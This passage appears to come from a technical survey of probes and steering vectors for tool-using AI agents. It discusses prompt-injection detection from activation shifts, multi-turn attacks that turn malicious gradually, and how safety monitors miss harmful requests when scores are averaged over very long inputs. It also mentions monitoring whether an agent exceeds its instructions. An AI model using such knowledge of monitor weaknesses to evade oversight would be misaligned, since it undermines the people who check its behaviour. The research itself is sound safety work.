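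However, in Qwen3.5-9B, even a random vector suppressed 73.8% of the calls in that test at 1.5 times the original strength. A researcher who increases the strength until the behaviour changes therefore needs to increase the strength of the random control as well.

Gong and colleagues repeated the τ²-Bench test in six more models. They had computed the vectors for two of these models from τ²-Bench conversations, so only the other four add evidence about whether a vector computed from short prompts works in long ones. The table includes Qwen3-8B for comparison and gives the result for a random vector in brackets.

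| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% (0.5%) | 83.0% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% (1.5%) | 70.0% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% (8.0%) | 73.0% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% (17.3%) | 69.0% (0.0%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% (2.0%) | 45.0% (0.0%) |

The vector both suppressed and induced tool calls in every model, and did so far better than a random one. But stronger suppression did not always come with stronger induction. In Granite, the vector suppressed nearly all calls and induced fewer than half, while in Qwen3-8B it was better at inducing calls than suppressing them. Each model may start out closer to calling a tool or closer to answering, so the same push has different results. This is more likely than the long context simply weakening the vector, which should shrink both effects.

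The test covers only the next token. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the induced calls chose a suitable tool or helped the customer, and they intervened at one decision at a time instead of steering a whole conversation. The reasoning mode was also off, so the model made each decision straight after the prompt. An agent that reasons first may decide whether to call a tool over hundreds of tokens, and it is unclear whether intervening at one of them would have the same effect. Still, this is good evidence that the vector transfers from short prompts to long traces when a model calls tools without writing out its reasoning.

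### Reading the need for a tool from multi-step traces

A monitor doesn't have to change an agent's behaviour, so steering strength doesn't matter. A probe can still fail in a new context if its threshold no longer fits or if it learned something specific to its training data.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next step in a multi-step agent trace requires a tool. The traces came from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, and at each step GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B read the conversation so far. They averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens before the decision, converted the averages into sparse autoencoder features at several layers, and fitted a linear probe to the features. For comparison, they also fitted probes directly to the activations.

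They then applied the probes unchanged to multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the tool-use benchmark that Qian and colleagues used to test ToolRL. The probes were already trained on multi-step traces, so this does not test whether they transfer from short prompts to long ones. The last column shows the accuracy of always answering that a tool is needed.

| Traces | Model | Probe on autoencoder features | Probe on activations | Always "tool needed" |
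|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Nemotron traces | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 81.8% | 52% |
| New Nemotron traces | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% | 51% |
| BFCL | GPT-OSS 20B | 87.6% | 84.7% | about 88% |
| BFCL | Gemma 3 27B | 77.7% | 81.9% | about 88% |

The probes clearly detect a signal in new traces from the same dataset. Probes on the activations do better than those on the autoencoder features, but Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder features because a person can inspect them. On BFCL, accuracy seems to stay the same or improve, and they say the tool-need probe remains aligned with the correct labels.

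That conclusion is hard to accept, because nearly all BFCL steps need a tool. Tatsat and Shater don't give the share directly, but their other figures imply it. GPT-OSS missed 10.8% of the calls it should have made, made a call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none, and agreed with the correct label on 83.6% of all steps. If $p$ is the share of steps that need a tool, then

$$0.892\,p + 0.437\,(1 - p) = 0.836, \qquad p \approx 0.88$$

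Gemma's figures give the same share. None of the four BFCL results therefore beats the constant answer by a meaningful amount, and Gemma's are well below it. The probes may still carry information on BFCL, because they could rank steps correctly but have the wrong threshold. Tatsat and Shater recommend recalibrating thresholds for new tools. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the AUC, would show whether the probes rank steps correctly.

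A second set of probes predicted whether the next tool action was low, medium or high risk. When the researchers moved the probes from Nemotron to BFCL, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 46.6% in GPT-OSS and from 88.5% to 43.7% in Gemma. The Nemotron accuracies are only slightly higher than always predicting low risk would achieve, since about 89% and 87% of the actions in those tests were low-risk. The researchers also had to assign risk levels to BFCL's tools using their own rules, so part of the fall may come from labels that don't match across the two datasets.

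The features that the tool-need probe relies on are another reason to expect it to work less well in a new setting. In GPT-OSS, the most important ones responded to numbers, mathematical expressions, measurements and formal language. Questions about share prices and balance sheets need a tool more often than small talk does, so a probe could do quite well on Nemotron by recognising the topic. That result would be weak evidence that the model itself has recognised that it needs outside information.

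One result is more encouraging for monitoring. On new Nemotron tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. It also falsely flagged about 23% of the Nemotron test steps that needed no tool. A monitor with those rates might help a person decide which steps to review, but not replace the review.

Fitting a new probe on the intended kind of task is more reliable than reusing an existing one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe trained on 180 tasks, each requiring a chain of three tool calls, reached an AUC of at least 0.80 on 450 new ones in every model. Because the training and test tasks have the same form, this is evidence that the method transfers to multi-call tasks, but it doesn't show how well a probe trained on single calls would work on them.

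### Probes on very long inputs

Tatsat and Shater's probe reads only the 32 tokens before a decision, so trace length hardly affects how the probe combines activations. Monitoring an entire conversation is harder. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. The long inputs were code repositories with a request before, after or between them.

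The way a probe combines its scores for individual tokens turned out to matter enormously. The simplest probe applies one direction $w$ to every token and takes the mean:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot a_j$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, while ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 4.5, and the probe flags the request. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about −1.0, almost the same as without the request. The direction responds to the request equally well in both cases, but averaging over the long input hides that response.

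An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has a milder form of the same problem. If it gives each token of the request 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request receives 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 1% in the long one.

Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because they contain more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token inputs would trigger a false alarm, compared with 59% of harmless 900,000-token inputs.

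Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and then uses the highest of these averages:

$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. A single unusual token has less influence than under a plain maximum, and text outside the window can't dilute the request's score. The table compares several ways of combining scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

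| Method | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, multi-turn | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, multi-turn | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
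| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

Each method misses roughly one in ten short attacks. The averaging probe misses nearly all long attacks, and the attention probe misses seven in eight. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe triggers too often on long inputs, but their results show no false alarms and many missed attacks.

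The first two rows matter most for the question of transfer. Both probes learn their direction from the mean over all tokens and differ only in how they combine scores at test time. With the moving average, the share of missed long attacks falls from 99.1% to 1.7%, while the rate of false alarms on long inputs rises to 13.6%. That rate is too high for a product with many harmless users, but it is far below the rate of correct detections. The direction evidently still separates harmful from harmless requests in an input of nearly a million tokens.

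Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The window-based probe did nearly as well when trained on short inputs.

The results are less reassuring for multi-turn attacks, which begin with harmless questions and become malicious over several turns. The false-alarm column uses conversations about security that stay harmless. The moving-average probe misses few attacks, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations, so it barely distinguishes them from attacks. The window-based probe misses about a quarter of the attacks, three times its rate on short prompts, even though its training data included multi-turn examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, also misses more attacks here than on short prompts, which suggests that multi-turn attacks are inherently harder to recognise.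 Combining the probe scores differently may not help much, because the evidence is spread over several turns and no short window contains all of it.

These error rates also depend on the alarm threshold. Kramár and colleagues set it using only short prompts, and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A threshold chosen on long or multi-turn inputs would give different rates. Similarly, estimates of how well a vector transfers depend on the steering strength.

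The Gemini probes are applied to users' requests, not the model's own reasoning, and the tests involve no tool calls. For an agent, the dilution problem applies mainly to properties of a whole run, such as whether the agent has at any point decided to exceed its instructions. A probe for backtracking can score each sentence separately, without averaging over the run. But it still needs a threshold, and in a run of thousands of sentences there are thousands of chances for a false alarm.

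## How tool outputs inside a trace affect activation measurements

An agent's trace mixes the model's own writing with tool outputs, as in the earlier example of the failing date test. Researchers who apply methods developed for uninterrupted reasoning to such a trace must make several new decisions.

### What the loss leaves out

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine over Wikipedia. The model reasons, writes a query, reads three retrieved passages and reasons again, and it earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference. Apart from a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, the objective for one trace is

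$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1} \min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\bigr)$$

Here $I(y_t)$ is 1 if the model wrote token $y_t$ and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the trace. The clipping limits the size of each update. A trace with 40 model-written tokens and 160 retrieved ones contributes 40 terms.

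When the researchers trained without this mask, average accuracy over seven question-answering datasets fell from 43.1% to 34.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 26.2% in the 3-billion-parameter model. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes a similar mask. *MaskSearch* (2025) uses one in both supervised training on written traces and reinforcement learning, so excluding tool outputs doesn't distinguish the two training methods.

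The model still uses the tokens that the loss excludes. In simplified form, an attention head computes its update for token $t$ from all tokens up to that point:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W a_s$$

The weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ determines how much token $s$ contributes, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The mask removes terms from the loss but not from this sum, so the loss on later reasoning depends on the activations at the retrieved passage. Training can therefore change how the model processes passages without teaching it to predict them.

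It isn't always obvious which text counts as the model's own. *R-Search* (2025) excludes retrieved documents from the loss but includes the evidence the model writes from them, which may follow the documents closely. In Search-R1, if the model neither searches nor answers, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The published definition of the loss mask mentions only model-written and retrieved tokens, so it is unclear whether the loss includes this text. A researcher looking for reflection in these traces could easily label it as backtracking, although the model didn't write it.

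### Activation shifts caused by outside text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, measured how outside text changes activations. They wanted to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that a model will read. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt twice, once with only the user's request and once with the document added, and took the difference:

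$$\Delta = a_{\text{request + document}} - a_{\text{request}}$$

Linear classifiers trained on these differences separated documents with a hidden instruction from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.99 in six chat models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The training examples contained only harmless instructions, while the test included malicious ones and jailbreaks.

A classifier could do well on this test by detecting a sudden change of topic, so the researchers hid questions about the document's own subject and worked similar questions into the clean documents as ordinary prose. In the smallest model, the classifier still reached 0.997 at layer 23, but only 0.577 at layer 7. On a harder private dataset with long documents and tool use, a classifier for a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 with it.

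At least in chat models from 2024, activations reflect whether the model has read text from outside sources as an instruction. Anthropic's later case study of fabricated search results is consistent with this finding. Neither result is about backtracking or uncertainty.

The subtraction is also harder to use in an agent's trace. Abdelnabi and colleagues ended both prompts with the same words, so the difference in activations could not come from the last token itself. The tokens just before and after a tool output are usually different, so their activations would differ even if the output had no effect on the reasoning.

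### Splitting a trace and averaging over it

Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o divide each response into labelled sentences. Before doing the same for an agent, a researcher needs a record of where each token came from, which the text alone may not provide. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) stops generation as soon as the model completes a code block, because the model might otherwise make up the tool's output. It also puts "Code Execution Result:" before each real output, a label that comes from neither the model nor the interpreter.

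The boundaries between model text and tool output also depend on the software. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to trigger a code interpreter. One runs the code when the model writes a stop marker, so it can miss a call if the model writes code without the marker. The other runs the code once the block is complete. The two methods could therefore divide the same model's traces differently.

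A window measured in tokens can cross the boundary between tool output and reasoning, even when that boundary is marked correctly. Ward and colleagues averaged activations from 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking. If an agent changes course fewer than eight tokens after an error message, that whole window falls before its current reasoning and probably inside the message.

Averaging causes a larger problem. Suppose again that activations have two entries, and that they average (3, 1) on the model's own tokens when it backtracks, (1, 1) on its other tokens, and (0, 5) on tokens in tool outputs.

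| What the researcher averages | Backtracking | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written tokens only | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Whole turns, with 80% tool output in backtracking turns and 20% in others | (0.6, 4.2) | (0.8, 1.8) | (−0.2, 2.4) |
| Backtracking sentences, compared with traces that are half tool output | (3, 1) | (0.5, 3) | (2.5, −2) |

In the second row, the backtracking average is 0.2 × (3, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 5). The resulting difference vector points almost entirely towards tool output, and its first entry has the wrong sign. If tool output made up 80% of both kinds of turn, the difference would be (0.4, 0), which has the right direction but only a fifth of the length.

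The mistake in the last row is easier to make because Venhoff et al. and Ward et al. both used the whole dataset as the comparison set. This was reasonable when the model had written all the text. In an agent's traces, the same comparison yields a vector that promotes backtracking and also pushes activations away from whatever is typical of tool outputs. The row is based on the assumption that backtracking is too rare to affect the dataset average.

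Leaving out tool tokens corrects these averages, but the tool output still influences later tokens through attention. If an agent usually backtracks right after reading a result, the backtracking vector will also include whatever the model computes after reading any result. A better comparison set would contain sentences that follow a tool output but in which the agent does not backtrack.

### A second query instead of "wait"

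An agent can reconsider an answer by taking another action, such as a search. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the question asks where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The model searches for the fragrance, learns that the singer is Britney Spears, and searches for her birthplace. The passage it receives names McComb, Mississippi. The model then searches for "McComb, Mississippi location" before answering.

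Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. Scanning the trace for words such as "wait" would miss it. But the reasoning before that search still lists finding the city and state as a remaining step, so the model may have failed to use the answer it already had. Forced answering, which Boppana and colleagues used on R1, could help distinguish these explanations. If the model gave the right answer when interrupted before the third search, self-verification would be more plausible.

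Counting queries would not identify backtracking either, because the second search was the next step in the problem. Annotators often need to read the preceding tool output to decide whether a query replaces a failed approach, checks an answer or looks up the next fact.

Error messages complicate the labels further. Bai and colleagues found that code that fails to run can still lead to a correct solution, because the failure prompts the model to revise its work. A probe trained on such cases might detect the error message in the context rather than the model's decision to change course. Uninterrupted mathematics traces don't contain these messages, so a probe trained on them can't use this shortcut.

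### Regenerating from the middle of a trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues' method of regenerating a trace from each sentence is harder to apply to an agent because the new continuations may include new tool calls. The recorded outputs can't be reused if the model sends a different query, and running the tool again may give a different result because a website has changed or the agent has since edited the files. Rerunning the tool is easy with Search-R1 because it searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. With a coding agent, the researcher would have to restore the files to their state at the point where regeneration starts.

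When the tool's output $O$ can vary, the variance of the outcome $Y$ has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid O)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid O])$$

Suppose a search returns the page the model needs half the time, and the model answers correctly in 90% of continuations with the page and 10% without it. It will be right in half of all continuations, as if it had not settled on an answer. But the search accounts for 0.16 of the total variance in correctness of 0.25, and the model for only 0.09. To measure how settled the model is at a given point, a researcher would have to hold the next tool output fixed, which is possible only when the continuations make the same call.

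### Reasoning continued from inserted text

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how well 15 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters continue from reasoning that is not part of their own solution. They note that agents' reasoning increasingly contains text from tools, but their experiments inserted only text written by reasoning models.

The main test interrupted a model's reasoning partway, inserted "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the same model's reasoning trace about a different question, and let the model continue. Each of the 15 models had solved every mathematics question in eight out of eight attempts, so a wrong answer most likely came from the insertion. The models still answered correctly 74.9% of the time on average. On a similar coding test with 14 of the models, the average was 59.1%.

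The researchers then repeated the mathematics test with distracting text from five other models. The 15 models averaged 74.4%, almost the same as before. An irrelevant passage did about as much harm whether or not the model had written it.

| Model | Training | Own text inserted | Other models' text inserted | Own text, at the very start | Own text, 80% of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
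| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | Distillation | 60.6% | 68.8% | 44.0% | 62.0% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | The same student, then reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 80.7% | 61.5% | 88.0% |
| DeepMath 1.5B | The same student, then reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation | 98.4% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | Distillation | 69.8% | 66.1% | 21.0% | 88.5% |
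| QwQ-32B | Includes reinforcement learning | 79.7% | 77.8% | 53.0% | 91.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 33.4% | 33.9% | 16.5% | 44.0% |

Across all 15 models, Li and Goyal found no consistent advantage for reinforcement learning over distillation. A small distilled model had the best score in the table, and a large model whose training ended with reinforcement learning had the worst. But these models differ in their starting points and data. The first three rows are a closer comparison because DeepScaleR and DeepMath both started from the R1 student. Both recovered much more often than it did.

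A controlled experiment by Li and Goyal gave the same result. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions. These students recovered less often than students of QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, even though the AM-Thinking-32B solutions were all correct. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery scores by 15.3% to 28.9% and closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest, but did not test, that imitation exposes a model only to successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to failed attempts and rewards recovery. If they are right, a purely distilled model is a poor substitute for an agent in studies of how models handle unexpected text.

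Distractions did the most harm when inserted at the start of the reasoning. Keeping the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning, which usually restates the question, raised the 32-billion-parameter student's average score from 69.8% to 84.7%. A tool output normally arrives after the model has begun to reason about the request, so the scores for later insertions are probably more relevant to agents.

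Text from another model isn't harmful in itself. When Li and Goyal began the reasoning with part of a stronger model's solution, every model kept at least 98% accuracy on questions it could already solve. The same kind of help rarely let models solve mathematics problems beyond their ability, and none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2% of a shared set of these problems.

These tests may overstate the disruption that tools cause, because they insert distracting text into the model's reasoning without marking it as external, whereas software usually labels tool outputs. But an error log looks much less like the model's own writing than another model's reasoning does, which could make real tool outputs more disruptive than the inserted text. Li and Goyal measured only final answers, so their results are at most indirect evidence about activations.

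### Training that collapses after tool feedback

Some developers blame unfamiliar tool outputs for unstable training. Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Training was stable when the model wrote a single response, but performance collapsed when it could read the interpreter's output and continue over several turns.

They argue that the interpreter's output differs from what the model saw in pretraining, which makes its next response more random and more likely to contain tokens it assigns low probability. Those tokens then become input for the following turn. In their published trace, the model's tokens have high probabilities in the first turn, some have low probabilities in the second and third, and the text is nonsense by the fourth. Masking the tool output does not prevent this, because the model still reads it.

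Improbable tokens also produce larger updates. For a sampled token $c$, the size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this expression is about 0.014 when the model samples the likely token and 1.4 when it samples the unlikely one. Other things being equal, the update for the unlikely token is about 100 times as large.

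Xue and colleagues address this by discarding every trace with a turn that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. With this filter, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for a text-only baseline.

The filter removes broken traces whatever broke them, so its success doesn't establish the cause. Multi-turn traces are also longer, which gives the model more chances to fail. Bai and colleagues list the mismatch between reasoning and tool feedback as one of three sources of instability, with badly defined boundaries and a fixed limit on tool calls. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes instability to abrupt shifts after tool results. But *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes it to reinforcement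 learning that over-amplifies control tokens, which disrupts the structure of tool use. On that account, the content of the tool's output need not be the problem.

Instability early in training does not show that tool outputs are still unfamiliar to a finished agent. Before training, Xue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.9% of MATH-500 problems using text alone and 18.0% with a code interpreter. After training, it solved 88.4% with the interpreter. Part of that gain may come from learning the format, but the model clearly became much better at working with tool results.

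### Whether reasoning probes fail on interleaved traces

None of the studies in this section tested whether the activation shifts caused by tool outputs make probes trained on uninterrupted reasoning fail on agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured shifts in activations but not their effect on a reasoning probe, and the training studies measured token probabilities and accuracy.

A shift matters to a linear probe only if it changes the probe's score. If a tool output changes an activation from $a$ to $a + \Delta$, the score becomes

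$$w \cdot (a + \Delta) + b = (w \cdot a + b) + w \cdot \Delta$$

Even a large shift $\Delta$ has no effect on the probe's score if it is at right angles to $w$. If $w \cdot \Delta$ is about the same for every sentence after a tool output, the probe still ranks those sentences correctly and needs only a new threshold. But the probe loses accuracy that a new threshold cannot restore if $w \cdot \Delta$ varies from sentence to sentence in a way unrelated to the behaviour.

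Results on other properties are somewhat encouraging. Gong and colleagues' tool-calling vector and the program-correctness probes in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* both worked in traces that contained tool calls. Backtracking may be harder to measure, because agents often backtrack in response to tool output. A probe's score on those sentences could rise because the model is changing course or simply because it has just read an error message. A probe trained only on traces without tool calls has no examples from which to learn the difference.
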